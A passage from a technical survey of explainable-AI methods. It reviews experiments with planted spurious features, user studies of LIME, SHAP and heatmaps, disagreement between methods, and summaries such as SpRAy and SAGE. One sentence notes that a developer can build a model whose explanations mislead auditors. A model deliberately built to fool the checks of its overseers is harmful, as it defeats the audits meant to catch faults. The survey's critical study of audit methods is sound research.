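A more demanding approach is to train a network to rely on a feature that the researchers choose. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) did this in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* with a convolutional network that tells birds from dogs. They tested 15 explanation methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP. To train the network, they pasted every bird onto a picture of the sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The trained network correctly sorted 97% of pictures of sky and bamboo with no animals in them, so it had learned to use the background.

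The researchers compared the heatmaps for 190 images with two versions of the correct heatmap. The first gives all the importance to the background. The second weights the background by the attributions it receives when shown without an animal. They also made heatmaps for pictures of clothing, using networks trained on clothing, on handwritten digits, and on birds and dogs, to see whether the heatmaps would show when a network was unsuited to the picture.

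| Comparison | Measure | LIME | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap and first correct answer | SSIM | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Heatmap and second correct answer | SSIM | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Clothing network and digit network | SSIM | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Clothing network and digit network | Rank correlation | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| Clothing network and bird-or-dog network | SSIM | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Clothing network and bird-or-dog network | Rank correlation | 0.18 | 0.07 |

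Both methods identified the planted background to some extent. For comparison, Integrated Gradients had the best score on the first version, 0.70, and a random heatmap scored almost zero. The second version is less informative because it is partly made from attributions, so a method can score well just by treating the background the same way with and without an animal. VarGrad, a gradient-based method, scored 0.98 on the second version but only 0.075 on the first.

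The correct heatmap isn't fully known in the first version either. The 97% accuracy shows that the background was enough for the network to reach its answer, but not that the network ignored the animals. If it also partly used the animals, a faithful heatmap would highlight them and get a lower score.

Judging heatmaps by eye can mislead. For a picture of clothing, a network trained on clothing and a network trained only on birds and dogs produced heatmaps that looked quite similar, but their rankings of the image's regions were largely unrelated.

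All 15 methods did badly at revealing mislabelled training images. Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels and used each method to explain the network's predictions for the affected images. They compared the heatmaps with those from a network trained with the right labels for the same images, and the structural similarity (SSIM) was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method. This may be because both networks used the same animal in the image but had learned different labels for it. If so, the heatmaps may have been correct even though they didn't help reveal the wrong labels.

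### Suspected and unsuspected features

In the background experiment, the researchers knew what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied what happens when the person reading the explanations doesn't know. They trained networks on X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. In each case, they planted a signal in the training images of one class: a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background.

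To check that a network had learned a signal, the researchers added the signal to images that the network had assigned to other classes. If more than 85% of these images switched to the class linked to that signal, the network counted as relying on it. A network counted as clean if fewer than 10% switched for each of the three signals.

They then tested four gradient-based methods: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop. They did not report results for LIME, SHAP or Grad-CAM in their main comparison, so the numbers apply to those methods only by analogy. The table gives the range of the four methods' average SSIM scores for the hospital tag.

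| Comparison | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network relies on the tag, and the image has one: heatmap against a map of the tag | 0.65–0.81 | 0.47–0.76 | 0.71–0.88 |
| Clean network, and the image has a tag: heatmap against a map of the tag | 0.46–0.61 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.73–0.81 |
| Image has no tag: heatmaps of the two networks against each other | 0.35–0.75 | 0.32–0.66 | 0.39–0.64 |

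The first row shows that if someone suspects a network uses hospital tags, the heatmap for an image with a tag will usually highlight it. But the second row shows that the heatmap will often highlight the tag even if the network doesn't use it, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that the network relies on it. For the dog photographs, the plain gradient's heatmaps matched the tag better for the clean network (0.76) than for the network that relied on the tag (0.71).

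The third row, on an unsuspected feature, simulates an auditor who has never thought about tags and has only images without them. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps would not alert this auditor to the problem. The scores support this conclusion less clearly than the paper suggests. Except for Guided Backprop, they are all 0.42 or lower, and the paper's rule of thumb is that 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity, so the heatmaps of the two networks did differ. However, two clean networks trained from different random weights may also produce different heatmaps, so a difference alone is not evidence of a fault or of reliance on a hospital tag.

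The blurred background was hard to detect even when the researchers knew about it. A heatmap can highlight the background but can't show that the blur is what matters.

The study also tested TCAV, which measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept that the user defines with example images. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied them as concepts, and it was less prone to false alarms than the heatmaps. When the researchers supplied only ordinary concepts, as an auditor who didn't suspect the tag or the stripes would, TCAV did not indicate a problem.

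Adebayo and colleagues describe similar findings from other tests with known answers. Kim and colleagues (2021) found that attribution methods often marked irrelevant features as important, even in simple settings. Bastings and colleagues (2021) planted shortcuts in text and found that how well each method worked depended on the task and the type of shortcut.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, dispute the claim that heatmaps contain no sign of an unknown signal. They first criticise the scores, because in a simple simulation heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the measure in the first row of the table, where a perfect heatmap scored 1. They propose replacing the human reader with a classifier trained to tell from a heatmap whether the network it explains relies on a planted signal.

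For each of three signals (a small square, a stripe and random noise), researchers trained 200 networks to recognise simple computer-generated shapes, 100 that relied on the signal and 100 that did not. They trained a classifier to tell the two kinds apart using heatmaps from 70 networks of each kind, and tested it on the other 30 of each. With Integrated Gradients, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on one set of images and 99% to 100% on the other, compared with 50% for guessing. On the second set, it was almost always right even for images that had no signal and belonged to unaffected classes, where people could see nothing unusual.

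This is good evidence that a planted signal changes a network's heatmaps in ways that people miss. It does not give auditors a way to find unknown signals, because the classifier learned from networks with the same signal, each labelled as reliant or clean. To build such a training set, an auditor would already have to know the signal.

### What this means for auditing a whole model

Auditing a whole model means finding out what it relies on, including features that nobody has thought of. An auditor who already suspects a feature can test for it more directly, for example by adding a hospital tag to a set of images and counting how many predictions change. Adebayo and colleagues used this test to establish which networks relied on the tag before they judged any heatmaps. Local explanations work best on suspected features, which the auditor can already test this way.

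An explanation can help an auditor find an unsuspected feature only if the explained input contains that feature. Suppose 1% of X-rays have a tag. An auditor who explains 20 random X-rays has an 18% chance of seeing at least one tag, and would need to explain about 300 for a 95% chance. The explanation must then highlight the tag, and the auditor must realise that it shouldn't matter. Studies of users address whether people do realise this.

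An experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues shows how much depends on this last step. They added ten artificial features that helped to predict the label in the training and validation data but not in the test data. They then trained pairs of random forests whose accuracy differed by no more than 0.1% on the validation data but by at least 5% on the test data. A simulated user used explanations to choose the better forest in each pair, and was right more often with LIME than with the method that removes words one at a time. But the simulated user could recognise every artificial feature in the explanations because it had a list of them, which a real auditor would not have.

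Explanations can still reveal faults that nobody was testing for. Grad-CAM heatmaps of doctors and nurses helped researchers notice a gender stereotype, because faces and hairstyles are visible, common and easy to name. An auditor can test such a suspicion by altering the inputs or the training data. But even if a hundred explanations show nothing suspicious, the model may rely on something rare, something diffuse like a blur, or something the auditor mistakes for a legitimate feature.

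All these experiments imitate accidental faults. Galinkin (2022) notes in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* that a developer can also build a model so that its explanations mislead. Reassuring explanations are therefore especially weak evidence when they come from someone who benefits if the model passes the audit.

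## Studies of people using explanations

The paper that introduced LIME reports three experiments on whether people notice a model's faults when explanations show them, and the results were encouraging. People did much worse in later studies that used different tasks, such as predicting a model's outputs.

### Huskies and wolves

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They trained it on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

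Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning saw ten of the classifier's predictions on photographs of wolves and huskies. Eight predictions were right, and the classifier mislabeled a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background rose from 12 to 25.

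LIME's explanations may not have caused all of this large change. No comparison group looked at the photographs a second time without explanations. Twelve students had already suspected the snow, and a second look at the two errors might have led others to the same idea. Nobody saw explanations of a sound classifier, so we don't know whether the students would have lost trust in that too. The classifier also had only one planted flaw, which was easy to see and name, so the test was easier than it would have been with a flaw such as a blurred background.

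### Choosing and repairing a text classifier

The other two experiments used messages from online discussion groups, which a classifier had to label as about Christianity or atheism. Some words in these messages predict the label for reasons unrelated to religion. For example, "Posting" appears in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those are in the atheism class. Ribeiro and colleagues trained one classifier on the original messages and another on a copy with many such words removed. They also collected 819 web pages on each subject to test both classifiers outside the discussion groups.

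| Classifier | Accuracy on test messages | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on original messages | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on cleaned messages | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The worse of the two classifiers scored higher on the test messages. Crowd workers with no expertise in machine learning tried to pick the better one by comparing explanations from both, with at most six messages and six words per explanation. Each version of the experiment had 100 workers. They were good at picking the better classifier in every version, including those where the words came from a simpler method that removes words one at a time. They did best when the explanations came from LIME and the messages were chosen to cover many important words.

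No group had to choose without explanations. The nearest comparison is an earlier study, cited by Ribeiro and colleagues, in which people looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on the same collection and did not notice its serious problems. This suggests that the explanations helped.

In the last experiment, crowd workers tried to repair the worse classifier. Ten workers each saw explanations of ten messages, with ten words per explanation, and marked the words that the classifier should not use. The researchers retrained the classifier once for each worker, leaving out the words that worker had marked. Five new workers then did the same for each of the ten new classifiers, and five more for each of the resulting 50, which produced 250 classifiers in the final round. Accuracy improved on the web pages, which the workers did not know existed. Over the three rounds, workers spent just under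 11 minutes per classifier and removed an average of 200 words when the messages were chosen for coverage, or 157 when they were chosen at random.

Accuracy on new data is a more convincing measure than the students' stated trust. But the workers already knew enough to do the task, because anyone can see that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism. The task also did not require them to understand the whole classifier, so a worker could mark all the right words for removal and still be unable to predict how the classifier would label the next page.

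### Predicting a model's outputs

Researchers call a model *simulatable* if a person can predict its outputs on new inputs, which is the first requirement for understanding a whole model. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) measured how much explanations help people make these predictions. It used two neural networks, one that labels film reviews as positive or negative and one that predicts from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000.

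In the *forward* test, participants studied 16 examples with the network's predictions, then guessed its predictions for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations added and guessed again for the same new inputs. In the *counterfactual* test, participants saw an input and the network's prediction, and guessed what the network would predict for an altered version of that input. They did this first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one.

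Participants never saw explanations of the inputs for which they had to guess the model's output, because a LIME explanation includes an estimate of that output and would usually reveal the answer. Hase and Bansal also chose the inputs so that the model was wrong on half of them. Participants therefore could not succeed just by working out the true label.

The study collected 2,166 answers from 32 undergraduates. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for three of the five methods, with 95% confidence intervals.

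| | Film reviews | Census records |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% |
| Change with LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 |
| Change with Anchors | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 |
| Change with four methods combined | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 |

LIME's improvement on the census records was the only clear one in either column. This result needs some caution because Hase and Bansal made 20 comparisons, testing five methods on both datasets with both types of test, and about one in 20 would appear significant by chance. Two did, this one and one for a method that compares inputs with typical examples. The results for film reviews are also uncertain, since the interval for LIME includes both a moderate benefit and a moderate harm.

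One of the film reviews shows how an explanation can fail. The network rated a review of a "bittersweet" film "rich with human events" as positive. LIME listed five words, all with weights smaller than 0.04, which suggested that changing them would make little difference. The altered version replaced three of them, so that the film became "teary" and "vibrant with devoid events", and the prediction changed to negative. Only 7 of 13 answers were right after participants saw explanations from the various methods. The weights measured the effect of removing words from the original review, so they could not show how the network would respond to a new word such as "devoid".

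Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction, on a scale from 1 to 7. LIME had the highest average rating on both datasets, 4.78 for film reviews and 5.36 for census records, although it barely changed participants' accuracy on the reviews. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people guessed better after seeing explanations they rated highly. Such ratings are therefore a poor substitute for testing what users learned from an explanation.

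Some recent tests use large language models instead of people. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these simulators can guess correctly without using the explanations, so a correct guess does not by itself show that an explanation was useful. Such tests can't show whether people now learn more from LIME, SHAP or heatmaps than they did in the human studies described here, which date from 2016 to 2022.

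### Judging predictions from heatmaps

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 studies of visual explanations, each with 50 crowd workers. Two of the methods tested, Grad-CAM and BagNet, produce heatmaps. BagNet is a network that makes a heatmap for each class and predicts the class whose heatmap has the highest total, much as CAM's cells add up to a class score.

In one task, workers saw a photograph of a bird with one prediction and its Grad-CAM heatmap, and judged whether the prediction was right. They believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the incorrect ones. On ImageNet photographs, the figures were 70.8% and 55.2%. The experiment shows that the heatmaps were little help in spotting errors. Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations encourage people to trust predictions even when they are wrong. The experiment does not quite show this, because no group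 judged the predictions without heatmaps, and the workers might have believed most of them anyway.

In a harder task, workers saw heatmaps for four possible classes, without the class names. They had to choose both the correct class and the class the network had predicted. Guessing would give 25% accuracy. The table shows their accuracy on birds.

| Method and question | When the network was right | When the network was wrong |
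|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM: which class is correct? | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| Grad-CAM: which class did the network predict? | 69.2% | 53.6% |
| BagNet: which class is correct? | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| BagNet: which class did the network predict? | 50.4% | 30.0% |

Asking workers what the network predicted is a fairer test of an explanation than asking them for the right answer, because a faithful heatmap may not reveal the right answer when the network is wrong. BagNet's results on the prediction question are the most surprising, because its heatmaps contain everything needed to work out the prediction and workers only had to pick the one with the strongest activation. When the network was wrong, they still did little better than guessing, apparently because the four heatmaps looked too similar to compare accurately.

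*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for asking people to rate vague qualities on fine scales. This criticism applies mainly to the evaluation of methods that compare parts of an image with stored examples, and less to the task of choosing one heatmap out of four.

The workers nevertheless valued explanations. On average, they would switch to a model without explanations only if it was 6.2 percentage points more accurate in low-risk uses, or 10.9 points more accurate in high-risk uses.

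### Data scientists and SHAP plots

Crowd workers are not the usual audience for SHAP, so it matters whether professionals do better. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model of income. Five used SHAP, and six used a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up one function per feature, so its plots show exactly what the model computes.

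The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, as if someone had filled in missing values. This made the model's predictions spike at 38. The researchers counted a problem as found if a participant expressed any confusion or suspicion about it, or asked for more tests. Participants found an average of only 2.5 of the six problems, and four of the 11 noticed the problem with age. Yet participants rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

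Some participants explained away faults that the tools showed them. One who used the GAM saw the spike at 38 and couldn't say why it was there, but decided that it made sense. One who used SHAP reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right".

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Those who used the GAM read their plots more accurately than those who used SHAP. For plots of single predictions, 5.6% of respondents across both tools could accurately describe what the scores meant, and 54.6% did not understand them at all. Since the GAM's plots are exact, part of the problem is how people read explanations, and making SHAP more faithful would not solve that part.

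About half of the respondents saw plots with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These respondents were less confident than the others that the model was reasonable, but no less willing to deploy it. About two thirds of all respondents gave the model a favourable rating for deployment. Those with more experience of machine learning, and those who read the plots more accurately, tended to give lower ratings.

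### When explanations disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 said they almost always used several explanation methods, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They were mainly concerned when methods differed on the top features, their order or their signs. Nearly all accepted that the numbers assigned to features were not comparable between methods.

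Krishna and colleagues used these concerns to define measures of how much two explanations agree. *Feature agreement* is the share of the top k features that the two explanations have in common. *Rank agreement* counts only the common features that also have the same position in both lists. Suppose one explanation ranks income, savings and age highest, in that order, and another ranks savings, income and debt highest. They share income and savings, but in different positions, so their feature agreement is 2/3 and their rank agreement is 0.

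Researchers compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods on tables, text and images. For a network that sorts news articles by topic, rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On the COMPAS data, which has seven features describing criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs had negative rank correlations for several of the defendants. Feature agreement, the share of top features that two methods have in common, was higher. This is weak evidence that the methods agree, because the researchers compared the top five features out of only seven. Any two such lists must share at least three features, and random lists would share 71% of their features on average.

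The highest and lowest agreement between methods both occurred on images. LIME and Kernel SHAP shared 95% of their top super-pixels, while the rank correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score individual pixels, was 0.001. Agreement may therefore depend heavily on how finely a method divides the image.

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. LIME with a narrow kernel and SHAP scored the features of the toy model OR very differently because they measure different things. One data scientist described two explanations of a rejected loan as contradictory because they gave bankruptcy opposite signs, but a gradient and a SHAP value can correctly have opposite signs. Users risk choosing between two explanations without noticing that they measure different things.

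Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from industry, pairs of explanations of a COMPAS network's predictions to see how they chose between them. In 68% of responses, participants said the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. When they saw a disagreement, they chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the cases where it was an option, and gradient × input in 7.0%. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned which explanation better matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition is especially risky in an audit, because it favours the explanation that hides any unexpected behaviour.

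Fourteen participants said they had seen such disagreements in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb to resolve them, five had no clear method, and two suggested measuring how faithful the explanations were. The paper's headline figure, that 86% used arbitrary rules or did not know what to do, therefore refers to 12 of these 14 people.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree more about them. This could reduce confusion, but agreement is not evidence that an explanation is sufficient. For example, SHAP and LIME can agree perfectly on two toy models, AND and OR, even though their explanations don't distinguish one model from the other.

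### Reading explanations as facts about the world

Researchers also use model explanations to learn about the data. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) searched more than 700 business papers that cited SHAP or LIME and found 150 that had used either method to explain a model. Of these, 42% drew conclusions about the data rather than the model. One paper claimed that SHAP revealed what makes hotel guests satisfied.

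Such a conclusion is justified only if the model describes the guests correctly and the explanation describes the model correctly. Even then, a negative SHAP value does not mean that a feature lowers satisfaction. Cleanliness could have a negative value just because a guest's room was less clean than average, as with the loan applicant's below-average income.

Ragodos and colleagues tested LIME and SHAP on simulated data in which every feature had a known linear effect. The explanations usually failed to match the true effects and often had the wrong sign, and they became less accurate as the number of features grew. These errors occurred even when the features were independent and the model predicted well. Dividing each SHAP value by the feature's distance from its average improved the match, as did averaging explanations over several accurate models, but neither removed the problem. They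 recommend using explanations to suggest hypotheses about the world, which researchers should test by other means.

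## Summaries of a model built from many explanations

Many different models can produce the same explanation, but a collection of explanations can narrow down the possibilities. For models with two binary features, SHAP values at two inputs were enough to recover every output. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed judging a model by a selection of explained predictions, and later researchers have averaged explanations or sorted them into groups. These summaries are short enough to read because they leave out part of the collection, but the omitted information can be important.

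### Choosing which predictions to show

SP-LIME, where SP stands for *submodular pick*, assumes that a user will look at only a limited number of explanations, B, and chooses which ones to show. It first runs LIME on all n inputs in a dataset. It puts the sizes of the coefficients, without their signs, into an *explanation matrix* W, which has one row for each input and one column for each feature. It then gives feature j an importance of

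I_j = √(Σ W_ij), summed over all inputs i

Because of the square root, a word with four times the total weight of another is only twice as important. The *coverage* of a set of inputs is the total importance of the features that have a non-zero coefficient in the explanation of at least one of those inputs.

Finding the B inputs with the highest coverage is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly for every large dataset. SP-LIME instead repeatedly adds the input that raises coverage the most. This greedy method guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage. The following matrix is for four messages from online discussion groups.

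| | "Posting" | "Host" | "God" | "evidence" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Message B | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Message C | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Message D | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Importance | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.32 |

SP-LIME first picks message A, which has a coverage of 0.95 + 0.77 = 1.72. B would then add nothing to the coverage, D would add 0.63, and C would add 0.63 + 0.32 = 0.95. SP-LIME therefore picks C next, and the two messages cover all four words.

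Ribeiro and colleagues tested the selection step by simulating a user who chose between two random forests. Each of the ten artificial features appeared in 10% of one class's reviews and 20% of the other's, except in the test data, where it appeared in 10% of both. The simulated user marked every artificial feature that appeared in the B explanations, counted the validation predictions that the marked features made untrustworthy, and chose the forest with fewer. Across 800 runs, LIME with submodular pick did better than any other combination of explanation and selection methods. When the user saw only a few reviews, it did far better than LIME with randomly chosen reviews. Coverage also helped the crowd workers who compared two text classifiers.

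The artificial features were common, which made them easy to cover. If two words each have a coefficient of 0.5, one that appears in 1,000 messages has an importance of √500 = 22.4, while one that appears in a single message has an importance of 0.7. SP-LIME would show the rare word late or never, even if it determined the prediction for that message. The method also needs features that mean the same thing in every input. Words meet this requirement, but the seventh super-pixel of one photograph is unrelated to the seventh of another. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested matching super-pixels by properties such as colour, but left this to future work.

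### Averaging SHAP values

Many scientists who use SHAP reduce the whole collection to one number per feature. They average the absolute SHAP values over the data, as Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) describe in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*:

score of feature i = average of |φᵢ(x)| over the inputs x

The absolute value stops positive and negative contributions from cancelling, but it also makes different patterns look the same. Suppose a bank's model scores customers as a + b. The feature a is 1 for incomes above the median and −1 for incomes below it, and b is 1 for existing customers and 0 for new ones. The bank explains its scores for existing customers, half of whom have incomes above the median. The baseline is a new customer with exactly the median income, for whom a and b are both 0.

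Income then has a SHAP value of 1 for half of these customers and −1 for the other half, while customer status has a value of 1 for all of them, so both features score 1. These scores depend on the baseline. If the bank used its existing customers as background data, customer status would be the same for everyone and would score 0, while income would still score 1.

A *summary plot* keeps the sign of each SHAP value. It has a row for each feature, and each row has a dot for each input, placed by SHAP value and coloured by the feature's value. With the new customer as the baseline, the income row would have two clusters of dots and the customer status row would have one.

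Even a summary plot can fail to show how features combine. The next table gives the SHAP value of x₁ for the three toy models and for the model that returns 1 when exactly one feature is on. The background data is the four possible inputs in equal numbers.

| Input | AND | OR | AVERAGE | Exactly one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 10 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
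| 01 | −0.375 | −0.125 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 00 | −0.125 | −0.375 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Average absolute value | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

All four models have the same averaged score for x₁, and the same is true for x₂. A summary plot would distinguish AVERAGE and the exactly-one model from the others, but AND and OR have identical plots. In both, the dots for x₁ are at 0.125 and 0.375 when x₁ is on, and at −0.125 and −0.375 when it is off. To tell AND from OR, a user has to know which value of x₂ goes with each dot. The full set of explanations includes this information, but the row for x₁ does not show it.

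### When a score of zero is wrong

Analysts often drop the features with the lowest averaged scores. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg prove that this is unsafe for marginal SHAP values, because a feature can have a SHAP value of 0 for every real input even though the model depends on it. Their example is a function on a ring-shaped set of data, but the same thing can happen with only four data points. In the grid below, the data contains only the four inputs directly above, below, left and right of the centre, and they are equally common.

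| | x₁ = −1 | x₁ = 0 | x₁ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ = 1 | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| x₂ = 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| x₂ = −1 | 3 | 0 | −3 |

When x₂ is 0, changing x₁ from −1 to 1 changes the output from −1 to 1, so the model uses x₁. For the input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the average output is 0 with neither feature known. With only x₁ known, it is ½(1) + ¼(−3) + ¼(−3) = −1, because the marginal method also runs the model on the corners of the grid. With only x₂ known, it is 0, and with both known it is 1. So x₁ contributes −1 if it is added first and 1 if it is added second, and its SHAP value is the average, 0. Its SHAP value is also 0 at the other three data points. SHAP gives all the credit to x₂, even though x₂ is 0 in both data points with non-zero outputs.

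Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose shuffling each column of the data separately before running SHAP, so that the inputs to explain include the corners of the grid. In the grid, this raises the score of x₁ from 0 to 0.5. They prove that if a feature's averaged score is small after shuffling, removing the feature has little effect on the model. This holds even for Kernel SHAP, however badly it approximates the exact values. The theorem justifies discarding low-scoring features but not ranking features by score, because a high score after shuffling may come entirely from impossible inputs.

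### Attributing the loss instead of the output

SAGE (Shapley Additive Global importancE), which *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020) presents, applies the Shapley formula once to the whole dataset. The payoff is the model's accuracy rather than its output:

v(S) = loss with no features known − loss with only the features in S known

SAGE measures loss as the average error of the predictions, and it averages the model's output over the possible values of the missing features. The SAGE values therefore add up to the model's improvement over always predicting the average, as *iSAGE* (2023) explains.

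Suppose a model predicts *a* + *n*, where the features *a* and *n* are independent and each is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The true outcome is *a*, so *n* is irrelevant. With neither feature known, the model predicts 0, and its average squared error is 1. The error is 0 when only *a* is known, 2 when only *n* is known and 1 when both are known. In either order, adding *a* reduces the error by 1 and adding *n* increases it by 1. The SAGE values are therefore 1 for *a* and −1 for *n*, while both features have an average absolute SHAP value of 1.

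SAGE is better for finding which features help the model predict, and averaged SHAP values for finding which change its output. Neither is automatically a good basis for choosing features. Sarpong and Commey cite counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen showing that the Shapley axioms do not guarantee a good selection. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) adds that SAGE, like conditional SHAP values, can credit a feature the model doesn't use if it is correlated with features that matter.

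### Grouping heatmaps

Averaging heatmaps pixel by pixel isn't useful if the important object is in a different place in each photograph. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) sorts the heatmaps into groups instead. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioners' body language.

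Lapuschkin and colleagues studied two image classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of small image patches. Both recognised horses well, but the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps for some horse pictures highlighted the lower left corner, where a tag named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. Cutting it out greatly weakened the prediction of "horse", and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse".

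The researchers had found the tag by looking at individual heatmaps. To search a whole dataset, they developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which has four steps:

1. Make a heatmap for every image of interest. Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score back through the layers and divides it among the inputs to each unit in proportion to their contributions.
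2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Group similar heatmaps by spectral clustering, which uses the eigenvalues of a matrix of their similarities.
4. Look for large gaps between successive eigenvalues, which indicate well-separated groups, and show those groups to a person.

SpRAy found four groups of heatmaps for the Fisher vector classifier's horse pictures. Heatmaps in one group highlighted a horse and rider, and those in another highlighted hurdles and other signs of horse riding. Heatmaps in the other two groups highlighted the source tag, one group for portrait pictures and the other for landscape pictures.

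SpRAy also revealed a flaw that the researchers had missed when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. The deep network accepted only square images, so the software had padded the edges of other photographs. For aeroplanes, this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. The researchers confirmed the problem by changing the padding, which strongly affected the network's output. This is the best evidence in this section that a collection of local explanations can expose a fault in a whole model, though a person still had to work out what the aeroplane group had in common. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* describes tools for running the same analysis on other models.

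### Averaging heatmaps by named part

SpRAy split one source tag into two groups because it compares the location of the highlighted areas in heatmaps, not their content. Hinns and Martens (2025) point out this weakness in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*. A watermark whose position varied between images would probably be split into several groups. Their alternative, Segment Attribution Tables, uses a segmentation model to outline named parts of each image, such as "mane" or "hooves". It averages the heatmap within each part, then averages the results for each name over all images.

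To test it, Hinns and Martens trained networks to tell horses from zebras and added a watermark to a random corner of some zebra pictures. They varied the share of zebra pictures with watermarks and made tables for test images that all had the watermark. The watermark stood out as influential once at least 15% of the zebra training pictures had it. Accuracy was less sensitive. When 25% of the zebra training pictures had watermarks, accuracy on clean and watermarked test images still differed by only 3.6 percentage points, though the difference reached 50 points for the networks that relied most on the watermark.

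The comparison somewhat favours the tables, because accuracy changes only when a prediction switches class. Measuring the change in the class score could have revealed a reliance on the watermark too weak to switch the class. Hinns and Martens also set the segmentation model to detect watermarks, so they were testing a feature they already suspected. The model can segment an image without a specified feature, but it may miss or mislabel the part that matters.

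Counting absent parts as zeros can also hide rare features in the tables. In one of the paper's examples, watermarks average 0.0135 and manes 0.0051 over the images that contain them. Suppose every image has a mane but only 20% have a watermark. If the images without a watermark count as zeros, the watermark average falls to 0.0027, below the mane average. The software offers both averages, and a user looking for rare shortcuts needs the one that leaves absent parts out.

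### A few explanations in place of hundreds

*EXPLAINREDUCE* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) treats each local explanation, such as a LIME surrogate, as a small model that can make predictions for other inputs. The method generates hundreds of explanations and measures how well each one reproduces the original model's output on every input in the dataset. It then selects k explanations to give as many inputs as possible at least one that is accurate to within a chosen tolerance. Another version selects k explanations to minimise the average error when each input uses the best of them. Both use a greedy search with the same 63% guarantee as SP-LIME, although for the second version the guarantee applies to the reduction in error.

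Seppäläinen and colleagues report that as few as five explanations can faithfully emulate the original model for many problems. This is stronger evidence about the whole model than SP-LIME's coverage, because it tests the explanations' predictions. But an input counts as explained if any selected explanation fits it. For a model that returns the absolute value of a number, the lines y = x and y = −x together fit every input exactly. For an input of 3, however, they predict 3 and −3, so a user also has to know that the first line applies to positive numbers. With five explanations and dozens of features, the rule for choosing an explanation could be harder to state than the explanations themselves.

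*Regional Explanations* tries to find such regions directly with a method called R-LOCO. For each feature, R-LOCO measures how much the prediction error on each input increases when the model is trained without that feature. This gives every input a list of increases, one per feature. R-LOCO then groups inputs with similar lists and uses each group's average list to explain all the inputs in it.

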